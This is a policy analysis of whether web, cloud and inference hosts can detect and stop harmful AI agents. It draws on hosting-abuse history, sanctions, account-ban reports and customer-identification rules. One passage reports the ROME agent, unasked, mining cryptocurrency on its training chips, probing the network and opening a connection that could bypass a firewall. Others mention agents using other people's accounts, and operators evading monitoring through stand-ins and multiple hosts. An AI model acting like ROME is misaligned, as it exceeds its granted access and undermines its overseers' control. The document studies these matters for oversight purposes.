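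The shell-company experiment suggests a cheap remedy. A regulator could send decoy customers to every reseller, publish the results and stop the worst firms from taking new business. Test purchases can reveal which hosts skip the identity check, although they cannot reveal a planned attack.

### Customers who hire someone to pass the check

Better supervision would not solve the problem of stand-ins. In the bank study, about a third of the replies requesting identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. A passport from whoever filled in the forms would apparently have been enough. Professional stand-ins, called nominees, are a normal part of the shell-company trade. One person may be the director of hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them or what they do.

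In 2009 police in Bangkok searched a plane carrying North Korean weapons to Iran and found that a New Zealand shell company had leased it. The company's papers named Lu Zhang, a real person, but identifying her did not lead to the people behind the shipment. Findley and colleagues recount in their 2014 book on the experiments that a court convicted Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address but soon released her because she plainly knew nothing about any other crime.

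Hiring a stand-in to rent a server should be at least as easy. The operator of the ticket agent could pay someone a small fee to open the account with their own passport and hand over the password. Even an agent with no owner could perhaps do this if it had a little money and could advertise online. A stricter passport check would make no difference, because the passport is genuine. The name the theatre got might belong to a student with no savings who thought opening the account was a harmless odd job.

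Banks can ask for papers showing who owns a company, but no document shows who controls an AI agent, so a host would have to infer this from what happens after the account opens. It could look for logins from a country where the customer does not live, or for payments from somebody else's wallet. One person with accounts at 20 hosts would also be suspicious, but the hosts would notice only if they compared their records. Penalties for people who lend their identities might also help, since the lender is the one person in the arrangement whom the police can find.

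## Web hosting firms and cybercrime

Formation agents and banks are supposed to check customers before serving them, whereas web hosting firms mostly act after somebody complains. Many of these firms are already cloud hosts, renting out the kind of server that an AI agent's operator would use. Criminals have been moving between hosts for about 20 years, so hosting offers the most direct evidence on displacement.

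### From a complaint to a disconnected host

Suppose the theatre notices that a server is attacking its booking system. Its technicians can look up the server's address in a public register, find the hosting company responsible for it and send a complaint with a log of the attack. The host usually forwards the complaint to its customer and asks for a fix. This makes sense because the customer may be a victim too, like the Modal customer whose program OpenAI's agents used as a base. If the customer does nothing, or the attack is serious, the host suspends the server.

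A host that ignores complaints still needs larger networks to reach the rest of the internet. The theatre can complain to these upstream networks, which can disconnect the host and all its customers. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, suggests that internet providers block a host's malicious addresses for a period such as 90 days, then ask for confirmation that the abusive customers have gone, and renew the block if nothing has changed. It also warns that blocking a whole network may cut off lawful traffic.

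Bulletproof hosts promise their customers that they will ignore complaints. Some demand so much paperwork that complaints stall, rather than refusing them openly. A legal duty to act on complaints would hardly change these hosts' behaviour, because their customers pay them to ignore complaints. The duty would have to bind the companies that supply them with servers and connections.

### The disconnection of McColo

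McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included fake pharmacies, distributors of child sexual abuse images and the controllers of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that can send spam on command. Spamhaus, a group that publishes blocklists of spammers, had warned about McColo for several years. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) recounts that complaints had no effect until the two networks connecting McColo to the internet saw the results of a Washington Post investigation. Both cut it off, and on 11 November 2008 the controllers of six major botnets lost contact with their infected computers.

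Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam fell by 70 per cent after the disconnection. By January it had risen 156 per cent from its low point, to roughly three-quarters of its old level, and by the second half of March it was back to the old level. If the recovery was fairly steady, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam. That was a good result, though a temporary one, given that two networks lost only one customer each.

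Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid exposing another host. This caution limited spam, at least for a while, but the sturdier botnets would make the next disconnection less effective. Spamhaus said McColo's disconnection would also lead the botnets' owners to infect more computers to replace those they had lost, and that it had probably harmed any police investigations of McColo's customers.

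### China's rule on domain names

Spammers also need domain names for the shops they advertise. For much of 2007 and 2008, a name ending in .cn, China's national domain, cost one yuan, or about 15 US cents. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and restricted registrations by individuals, and the lowest price rose to about $10. According to Spamhaus (2009), companies had to supply their credentials and a stamped seal, and many foreign networks had already started blocking emails with .cn links. Those blocks would also have hurt honest Chinese businesses.

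Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the domain names that appeared in spam before and after the change to .cn's price and paperwork in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*. Spammers almost stopped registering new .cn names within days. They went on advertising old ones for six weeks, so they seem to have kept a stock. They then switched to Russia's .ru domain, where new registrations reached the level previously seen in .cn, and the total volume of spam did not change. Because the price and the paperwork changed together, the study cannot show which drove the spammers away.

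Russia was due to introduce a similar policy on 1 April 2010, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Spam Site Registrations Flee China for Russia* (2010). It seems to have worked less well, at least at first. eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that in a later August, .ru names still made up a third of the different domains one security company found in spam.

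Liu and colleagues also studied eNom, a large American seller of domain names, which agreed in September 2010 to act on reports about illegal pharmacies. Of the 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains they had identified at eNom, the company froze 825 over the next few months, and the owners moved another 151 to other sellers. This hurt spammers more than the Chinese rule did, because that rule left their existing domains working. But eNom had sold only 9 per cent of the pharmacy domains in the study, and spammers could register new ones elsewhere.

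Liu and colleagues conclude that local measures are likely to be ineffective and that stricter registration rules, such as requiring photo identification, would have to apply worldwide. They add that freezing a domain name does little good unless it is done within the name's useful life, which averaged less than six days in one spam operation. An AI agent might need a server for even less time.

### Inside a bulletproof host

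In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police shut down MaxiDed, a large bulletproof host registered in Dominica, and seized more than seven years of records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) used these records in *Platforms in Everything* to study how the business operated.

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse each server allowed. It had no network of its own, but it found the customers, handled payments and kept 20 per cent of each sale. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, most of which could hardly have known about MaxiDed. Only 24 per cent of the public address records for 220 servers at 22 reputable hosts showed that the host had assigned the address to another business, and none named MaxiDed.

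About 6,800 customers paid for servers, and two-thirds of them bought at least one that allowed abuse. The median price of a virtual server (a share of a physical machine) was $35 a month if it allowed abuse and $25 if it did not. Servers for the riskiest activities cost $174, about three and a half times as much as the median server that did not allow abuse.

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the original host shut down the server. They managed this risk by renting for shorter periods, typically one month instead of three for the riskiest activities. The original hosts ended about 19 per cent of these high-risk rentals early, and the typical affected customer lost six days. Six days at $174 a month are worth about $35, so the risk of a shutdown added only about $7 to the average cost of a rental. This estimate excludes the trouble of moving to another server, but the risk of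 a shutdown is still a very weak deterrent.

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years but had only about $280,000 left before paying for staff, offices and equipment, and it lost money in its last two years. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that even a small increase in costs might make such a business unsustainable. However, MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing site, a major distributor of child sexual abuse material, which earned them about $4.4 million. The site left MaxiDed with some $400,000 in unpaid bills. The owners might well have kept an unprofitable host running to supply the site.

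Cutting off MaxiDed's supply of servers would have been difficult. Fifteen hosting companies provided half of the servers it sold for abuse, so stricter rules for those 15 would have affected much of the business. But its merchants had hundreds of other companies to rent from, and customers had bought only a fifth of the abuse-permitting packages on offer. Payments were a better target until MaxiDed added more and more cryptocurrencies.

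### The sanctions of 2025

Western police can rarely arrest people who run hosts from Russia, so governments have turned to sanctions, which freeze a host's assets and forbid businesses in the sanctioning country to deal with it. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the government can impose civil penalties for violations on a strict-liability basis. An American network that serves a listed host can therefore face a penalty even if it took reasonable care. In effect, the network is liable as a gatekeeper for any customer on a published list. It can detect wrongdoers with little effort because the government has already identified them, but the list has to be up to date.

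The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian host Zservers in February 2025. Australia accused it of providing infrastructure used to store and release data on millions of customers of the health insurer Medibank, according to Willkie (2025), a law firm. On 1 July the United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, which it accused of serving ransomware groups and an online drug market.

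According to *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, Aeza began moving its US addresses within 24 hours to a Serbian company that had not existed before the announcement. Hypercore, a British company with links to Aeza, appeared on 3 July. The Record reported that the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore as an Aeza front in November, more than four months later.

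The European Union sanctioned the owners of Stark Industries in May 2025, about 12 days after news reports had revealed the plan, which gave them time to prepare. They moved much of the company's address space to a new company, and the service continued under another name. Recorded Future called the sanctions "largely ineffective", according to KrebsOnSecurity.

On 19 November 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, whose director, Aleksandr Volosovik, had served ransomware gangs for years. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to launch attacks and profit from them. Volosovik's service apparently kept running until late April 2026, when it failed for several days. A Moscow court had placed Volosovik under house arrest in a payment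 fraud case.

The security company Intel 471 tracked 2,240 domains belonging to Volosovik's customers for its August 2026 report, *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge*. By June 2026, 1,439 were still active, and 80 per cent of those still used his known servers. The other 801 were inactive, though some would have been anyway, since criminals often abandon domains quickly. Intel 471 calls the disruption only partially effective because the authorities targeted Volosovik but left the servers running.

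It also describes a more fragmented market, in which new services, some started by former resellers, compete with a few long-established hosts for customers. These newcomers may be less reliable and worse at hiding, but regulators would have more of them to find and customers would have more hosts to choose from.

### Upstream networks that act only when forced

The sanctioned hosts still needed upstream networks. Recorded Future found that about half of Aeza's IP address blocks reached the internet through aurologic, a German company that also connected more than a dozen other high-risk hosts. Some of these depended on it entirely, so aurologic could have seriously disrupted them by ending their service. Aurologic's chief executive said that the company had no contract with Aeza Group, investigated abuse and complied with German law.

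Recorded Future complains that many upstream networks intervene "only when legally compelled". If so, a legal duty could achieve more than a voluntary code. Networks could comply by checking who is asking for a connection. In 2025 somebody used a forged agreement to register a network in the name of a Hamburg software company, and connected it through aurologic. A basic check against public company records could have exposed the fraud. A cloud that rents servers to unidentified agents, as Conway Cloud set out to do, would also need upstream networks.

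A British network dropped Aeza in 2024, and Aeza moved its business to aurologic. Duties on upstream networks would therefore have to cover several countries. They would also have to make an exception for a careful host with a few bad customers, because disconnecting it would cut off all its other customers too.

### Does moving criminals around achieve anything?

One can conclude from this history that duties on hosts are futile. Spammers left .cn but sent no less spam, and Aeza acquired a new front company in two days. If a country imposed strict duties on its hosts, they might therefore lose customers to foreign hosts while its residents suffered just as many attacks.

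An alternative view is that forcing criminals to keep moving helps because they pay more for a worse service. According to CISA's guidance, following its advice may also lead them to hosts that answer complaints. Intel 471 found some evidence of this. Of the 283 active domains that had left Volosovik's known servers, 84 had moved to Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and others had gone to firms such as Amazon. But Cloudflare often relays traffic for websites hosted elsewhere, so some of the 84 may still have been on a bulletproof server.

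The second view is more convincing as a description of what happens, but the extra cost has to be large enough to change someone's decision. An operator who expects to steal $100,000 won't be put off by paying $174 for a server instead of $50. But the ownerless agent in the earlier example, with $600 in its wallet, could run for only eight months instead of a year if its server cost three and a half times as much.

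Unreliable hosting also hinders long-running agents more than short-lived ones. The break-in at Hugging Face was over within days, so a host that might cut the agents off within a month would have been reliable enough for it. An agent meant to run for a year would have to move between hosts repeatedly without losing its memory or its money. Host duties should therefore work better against long-running agents, including ownerless ones, than against quick break-ins, unless hosts can respond within hours.

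None of these studies measured how many of the criminals turned away by one host did the same harm from another. Without that figure, the economic models can't be used to work out how much screening is worthwhile. After the .cn change, apparently almost all the spammers carried on elsewhere.

### Hosting and Kraakman's conditions

Hosting meets the first condition, that ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers. Intel 471 had known Volosovik's real name since 2017, and US prosecutors obtained a secret indictment in 2024, but neither stopped the business. Its customers were presumably even harder to punish.

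The second condition, weak private incentives, is mostly met. McColo stayed online through years of warnings because the harm fell on strangers. But reputable networks respond to embarrassment, as McColo's upstream networks did. The Chinese registry also had a reason to act, because foreign networks were refusing emails with .cn links.

Hosting does worst on the third condition, reliable prevention. Removing one supplier has usually reduced abuse only temporarily or not at all. Joint action by many countries might work better, but nobody has tested that.

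Web hosts partly meet the condition that a gatekeeper can detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Victims do much of the detection by sending complaints, which a host can check at little cost when the evidence is good. Blocklists of known offenders, however, miss a lot. In 2017 the most successful of five blocklists flagged fewer than a fifth of the web domains on MaxiDed's servers, although some of the rest may have been lawful.

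### Are AI chips harder to replace than servers?

MaxiDed's customers could easily find another server because ordinary servers are plentiful and similar. Large AI models run on specialised chips that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A company that owns thousands of these chips has assets a court could seize, and it cannot hide them by registering a new company. Such a host may also be more willing to refuse suspicious customers when chips are scarce, because it loses little revenue by turning one away if others are waiting.

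This makes displacement harder for an operator who wants to rent the chips and run a large model privately. But most operators can buy a model's outputs from an inference host or a reseller, and need only an ordinary $25 server to run the rest of the agent. Resellers could create a marketplace like MaxiDed's, where many small sellers offer access to machines they do not own.

The developer of a closed model could cut off such resellers. It would be in a stronger position than any of MaxiDed's 394 suppliers, because customers could not get that model elsewhere. Operators could still avoid this control by using open-weight models. The protection that scarce chips provide therefore depends on how much worse an agent performs with an easily obtained model, and it will shrink if chips become cheaper or small models improve.

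## What cloud and inference hosts can detect and stop

Scarce chips give a host power over an operator only if the host can tell which customers to refuse. Inference hosts can do this better than cloud hosts, but both miss a lot.

### What a cloud host can see

When the ticket agent's operator rents a server, the cloud host gets a name, a billing address, card details and the internet addresses the operator logs in from. It records the machine type and hours of use for billing, and monitors power and network traffic to keep its equipment working. Lennart Heim and colleagues report in *Governing Through the Cloud*, based partly on interviews with six commercial providers, that hosts already collect most of this information. A customer can falsify much of the identity information but not the billing records, which the host produces itself.

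The host cannot tell from any of this what the agent is for. Hosts normally design their systems so that they cannot inspect a customer's code and data, and their contracts let them look only with permission, to keep the service running, or when the law requires it. Encryption also hides the content of most web traffic. The host can see that the server is exchanging data with the theatre's website, and how much, but not whether the agent is buying a ticket or breaking into the booking system.

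Confidential computing hides even more from the host, because the processor keeps the customer's code and data in a protected area that the host cannot read. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The same hardware could let a customer prove one fact about its software, such as which safety test a model has passed, without revealing anything else. That would help a customer who wants to show compliance, but an operator with a harmful agent is unlikely to volunteer such proof, and no test proves that an agent will never carry out an attack.

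### What an inference host can see

Because the inference host runs the model at every step, it sees the operator's instructions and each tool call (a request for the agent's software to do something, such as open a web page or run code). It usually sees the results too, so it may be able to follow a break-in from start to finish.

The text doesn't show whether the operator had permission. A security firm testing the theatre's website with the theatre's consent would send much the same requests as a thief. The host also can't see how the customer uses its outputs elsewhere, a limit Anthropic notes for covert political campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

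Some business customers' contracts require the inference host to delete prompts and outputs almost immediately. An automatic filter can still check requests as they arrive, but investigators cannot reconstruct an attack afterward.

A host may also fail to check what it can see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on one category of traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people giving feedback on the models had this unfiltered access. An inspector would therefore need to check both whether a host has a filter and which traffic it covers.

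| Information | Cloud host | Inference host |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login address | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Machines rented and hours used | Yes | Only its own machines |
| Which websites the agent's server contacts | Usually | Only if the agent's messages mention them |
| Prompts and outputs | Not normally | Yes, though it may not keep them |
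| Tool calls and their results | Not normally | Usually |
| Harm to the victim | Only if someone complains | Only if someone complains or the messages reveal it |

### Four roles for compute hosts

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for hosts in regulating advanced AI. As securers, hosts would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about customers and their use of computing power, which could help investigators after an incident. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and whether they are doing what they claim. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

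The roles work together most easily when a developer is training a very large model. If the law requires developers to report training runs above a certain size, the customer declares what it is doing and the host checks the declaration against the hardware and hours it bills for. If they don't match, the host reports the mismatch or stops the work. A US reporting rule that lasted from 2023 to January 2025 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 of the best chips then available, running for 90 days. So few customers can rent that much hardware that a host could investigate each one thoroughly.

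Hosts can also recognise training without reading any code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine routine readings from graphics chips, such as temperature and power, to distinguish training from other work. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and wrongly labelled other work as training 3.06 per cent of the time. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in distinguishing between training, running a model and non-AI work, using only a chip's power draw. Someone outside the machine can measure power draw without the operator's cooperation.

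### Agents that use little computing power

These methods are much less useful for finding a harmful agent, because knowing whether a chip is training or running a model doesn't show what the model's outputs are for. Measuring the amount of computation doesn't help either. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). An agent that produced ten million tokens would use 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one fifty-millionth of the US threshold. The ticket agent's cloud host would see even less computation, because it does not run the model.

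Record keeping still works for small agents, since the host's records could link the server used to attack the theatre to a customer account. Closing accounts, the simplest kind of enforcement, also works, because a host can close a small account as easily as a large one. Better security would also help by making it harder for agents to use other people's accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

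The proposal fails at verification. Heim and colleagues think that, with the methods of 2024, a host cannot check what a customer's code does without seeing the code or data. They think a host therefore cannot yet identify one dangerous model and shut it down while leaving the customer's other work running.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They conclude that hosts can do most about risks from large-scale training and deployment, and their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models. Their main argument therefore doesn't cover most inference hosts, although they think the same roles could be useful there. They also warn that a company with its own data centres has little reason to report itself, and suggest inspections or whistleblower protection. Either measure would have suited OpenAI's tests better than a duty to check customers.

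### How a firewall caught ROME

In one case, a cloud host's alarms did catch an agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Alibaba researchers on an agent model called ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured server or an outside intruder.

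The violations recurred irregularly over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its own records and found that they matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team could see ROME starting the actions that caused the traffic. ROME had used chips meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

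The firewall detected the problem, but only the customer's logs showed that an agent had caused it. Still, a host that sees a server attacking neighbouring servers can contact the customer or suspend the machine without knowing whether a person, a virus or an agent is responsible.

ROME was a fairly easy case, though. Mining produces recognisable traffic, whereas an attack on a booking system can look like normal traffic from a busy customer. The researchers also had detailed logs and wanted to know what was happening, while an operator who profited from the mining would have no reason to investigate. Even though the researchers were cooperative customers, the problem continued after the first alarm.

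### What account bans have caught

Inference hosts have published more evidence, mainly in reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic describes bans between December 2025 and August 2026 for hacking, fraud, surveillance and other misuse.

Bans seem to work best when the text reveals the plan before much harm has happened. Anthropic banned an account that had produced at least 8,913 articles for about 70 invented news sites, and traced the account to a French advertising company. The account had repeatedly asked Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Few real readers had responded to the articles before the ban. A cloud host serving one of those sites would probably have seen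 only what looked like a small news website.

A host can sometimes stop an operator it cannot fully identify. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China and had hidden their location. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators of one group worked for. A ban like this may prevent harm, but it does not identify anyone a victim could sue.

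These reports cannot show what share of harmful customers the hosts catch, because the companies choose which cases to publish and nobody outside them can count the cases they missed. Anthropic describes its published cases as notable rather than typical. Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards generally effective but acknowledged that criminals continually look for ways around them.

### Misuse that hosts caught late

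Some operators did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign lasted a month and used stolen keys, the secret codes that let software use a paying customer's account. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used another stolen key for about three weeks. In both cases the activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners, so identity checks would have helped as little as in the Hugging Face attack.

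A month is far longer than the attacks themselves take. One of the ShinyHunters intrusions went from a single stolen code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a next-day response would also have been too late.

Hosts also depend on outsiders to notice misuse. A tip from outside researchers led Anthropic to discover that a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic was using Claude. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). These cases suggest that a duty to receive and act on outside complaints could be as useful as a duty to monitor.

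A host can read every message and still miss a scam. In one dating scam, Claude played invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed that users thought they were talking to real people or that the operator was charging them for it. The host had to look at the whole business to discover the scam.

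Banned customers can return under other names. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models, then switching to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned those. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had earlier attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three other Chinese AI developers. Few operators have the resources of a large AI company, but an operator with one agent may need only one account.

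### Ninety harmful customers and 10,000 innocent ones

The earlier example of a host with 100,000 customers used a single false-alarm rate, meaning the share of innocent customers a test flags. The table varies that rate for a host with 1,000,000 customers, 100 of them harmful. It assumes the test again catches 90 per cent of the harmful customers and an employee needs half an hour to review each case.

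| False-alarm rate | Harmful customers caught | Innocent customers flagged | Harmful share of those flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% | About 5,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% | About 550 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% | About 95 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, cutting off every flagged customer would be hard to defend, because each has less than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. In the earlier example of a host with a $10 margin, excluding a customer benefited society only if that chance was more than about 22 per cent. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, the chance is nearly one in two, which would justify exclusion on those figures, though a quick review first would still spare many innocent people.

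A rate of 0.01 per cent is very demanding. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate would flag about 30,600 innocent customers, and they were testing for something much easier to define than bad intentions. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate in classifying large AI workloads may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator.

The false-positive rate also has to cover the whole period in which the host monitors customers. If a test has a 0.01 per cent chance of flagging an innocent customer each day, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 36,000 of every million innocent customers at least once in a year. In practice it would probably flag some customers repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected.

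Adding a second test and flagging only customers who fail both would reduce false alarms, but probably by less than if the tests' errors were unrelated. If they were unrelated and each test had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, only about 100 innocent customers would fail both. The two tests together would catch 81 harmful customers instead of 90, which seems a good trade. But a security researcher who studies attacks could easily fail both tests for the same reason.

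### Cutting off lawful customers

Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Anthropic's January 2026 figures for the previous six months were 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold.

These figures don't give a false-alarm rate. The number of appeals in early 2026 was only about 3.5 per cent of the number of bans, and some of those appeals may have concerned earlier bans. If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts. If people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That figure is almost certainly much too high, because fraudsters with thousands of disposable accounts have little reason to appeal. The growth in successful appeals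 could reflect more mistakes, more generous reviews or both.

The damage from a mistaken ban depends on the service. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can often switch to another. A company that loses its cloud servers may lose its website, its email and access to its records, and moving them elsewhere can take weeks. Cutting off a reseller hurts all its customers.

Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts slow or limit suspicious work while someone investigates, much as a bank holds a payment. A cloud host could block a server from contacting the theatre while leaving the customer's own website online. An inference host could refuse a single request, or cancel a stolen key while keeping the owner's account open. Such quick, limited action seems a better response to a three-hour attack than an immediate ban or a long inquiry. The host would still need someone who could lift the restriction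 promptly, especially for customers such as Hugging Face, which was locked out while investigating an attack.

### When several hosts serve one agent

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI rarely stay on one platform and may use different models at different stages. In the dating scam, Claude held the conversations while other companies' models suggested replies for human workers and produced pictures. The matplotlib agent also used several providers. A host that detects such an operation may be able to stop only its own part.

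Large training runs are harder to divide than an agent's work. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would need more than ten hosts with enormous clusters to keep a next-generation run below a well-chosen threshold at each host. An agent doesn't need such clusters, so its operator can divide the work between two ordinary accounts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that a customer refused by one provider can spread work over several providers or countries.

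Hosts could compare evidence, and some already do. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating scam, and OpenAI shared its findings on the Cambodian network with other companies and the authorities. Companies usually share evidence after someone has identified an operation, so it helps more to stop the next attack than the current one. Routinely sharing customers' messages would catch more, but it would intrude on customers' privacy, as already described. Sharing stolen keys, payment details and server addresses from confirmed cases would be a more proportionate start.

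Resale makes it even harder to know who is responsible. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model. Anthropic could read the requests but had no contract with the people who wrote them, and banning the accounts that relayed the requests would not have identified a harmful operator among Moonshot's customers.

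### Open-weight models on rented or owned machines

If an operator runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, no inference host reads the prompts. The cloud host may be able to tell from hardware readings that the machine is running an AI model, but thousands of lawful customers also run AI models. The host can still respond to unusual traffic and complaints, as it could with any other server. If the operator owns the machine, detection falls mainly to the victim and to other services the agent needs, such as payment companies and internet providers.

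It is unclear how many harmful operators will run open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI reports that China's covert online operations emphasise open-weight models run locally, yet the two groups it banned in June 2026 were using ChatGPT. The thieves and companies in Anthropic's cases also went to considerable trouble to use Claude, so they still seem to see an advantage in closed models. But a closed model's host can observe only the people who use that model, so its reports would not include operators who have already switched to their own machines.

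## Customer-identification rules for cloud computing

A cloud host usually can't tell what a customer's software is for, so governments have tended to ask hosts to identify their customers instead. The United States began work on such a rule in 2021 and seems never to have finished it. It does require data centres to check their customers, but those checks are meant to keep advanced chips from China's AI developers. India went further in 2022 and required cloud hosts to keep identity records on all their customers. Neither government was thinking mainly of AI agents.

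### Two executive orders

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. Commerce's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), explains that hackers could attack a US target and then quickly move to another rented server. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not know their customers' names, so even a court order might not reveal who had been using a server.

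Commerce asked for comments that September and received 21. Commenters generally supported identity checks for all new customers, not only foreign ones. But some predicted the rule would fail because hackers know how to avoid identification, and most worried about the cost. Commenters also reported that hosts had no standard set of questions for new customers, though most hosts required an email address and a means of payment.

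Janet Egan and Lennart Heim later proposed applying such checks to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published in October 2023. They argued that US controls on chip exports left a gap, because a company that could not buy the chips could still rent them. Under their proposal, which borrowed from banking, hosts would identify customers whose use of computing power exceeded a threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would exempt most customers and change as the technology did.

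Much of the later American policy resembles this proposal, although it's hard to say how much the paper influenced it. The identity checks date from Trump's 2021 order, Microsoft was calling for something similar by the middle of 2023, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the month the paper appeared. Under Biden's order, US hosts would also have to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models and make their foreign resellers check identities.

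### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The US Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. It applied to US providers and resellers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing power, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The rule set no minimum size, so it would have covered even a foreign customer with one cheap server.

A host would first have had to find out whether a new customer, or anyone who really owned the customer, was foreign. If so, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed. Hosts could have designed their own verification methods to suit their size and risks.

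The duty on foreign resellers would have worked through contracts. Commerce has little direct power over a small reseller in another country, but that reseller depends on the American host whose servers it resells. The host would have had to make sure the reseller checked identities, and stop supplying it if it didn't. Card networks put the same kind of pressure on sellers' banks. The rule would have reached some of the small firms that are hardest for a regulator to supervise.

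A host would have had to report any deal it knew could let a foreign customer train a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and described the training run. The Commerce Department would have decided which models counted and updated the criteria as necessary.

The proposal also let hosts apply for an exemption from the identity checks by describing their programmes for preventing abuse. Commerce would have exempted a host if its programme followed good security practice. This was sensible, because a host that catches attacks early probably protects people better than one that only records its customers' identities. Some commenters had opposed any exemption as contrary to the order's purpose. They had a point, because if an attack got past an exempt host's defences, the host might be unable to tell the victim which customer was responsible.

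Finally, Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts for a particular foreign person with a record of abuse, or for customers from a country where many people used American servers for attacks. It would have had to investigate first, but a ban on a whole country would still have hurt many honest customers. Commenters also warned that foreign customers might move to hosts outside the United States.

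The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order but left his own earlier order in place. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports and for the explicit duty on foreign resellers, but Commerce could still finalize the basic identity-check requirements.

California nearly adopted a rule that covered Americans too. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train one of the largest models, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

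### Checks that come with advanced chips

Since then, the US government has imposed customer checks through export controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The bureau had presumed it would refuse such sales, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions (Federal Register, 2026).

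Several conditions cover remote use of the chips. The exporter must confirm that military users, weapons programmes and certain blacklisted parties will not get access, and send the bureau a description of how the buyer checks its customers. It must also list any intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's agreement to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone the exporter has not disclosed.

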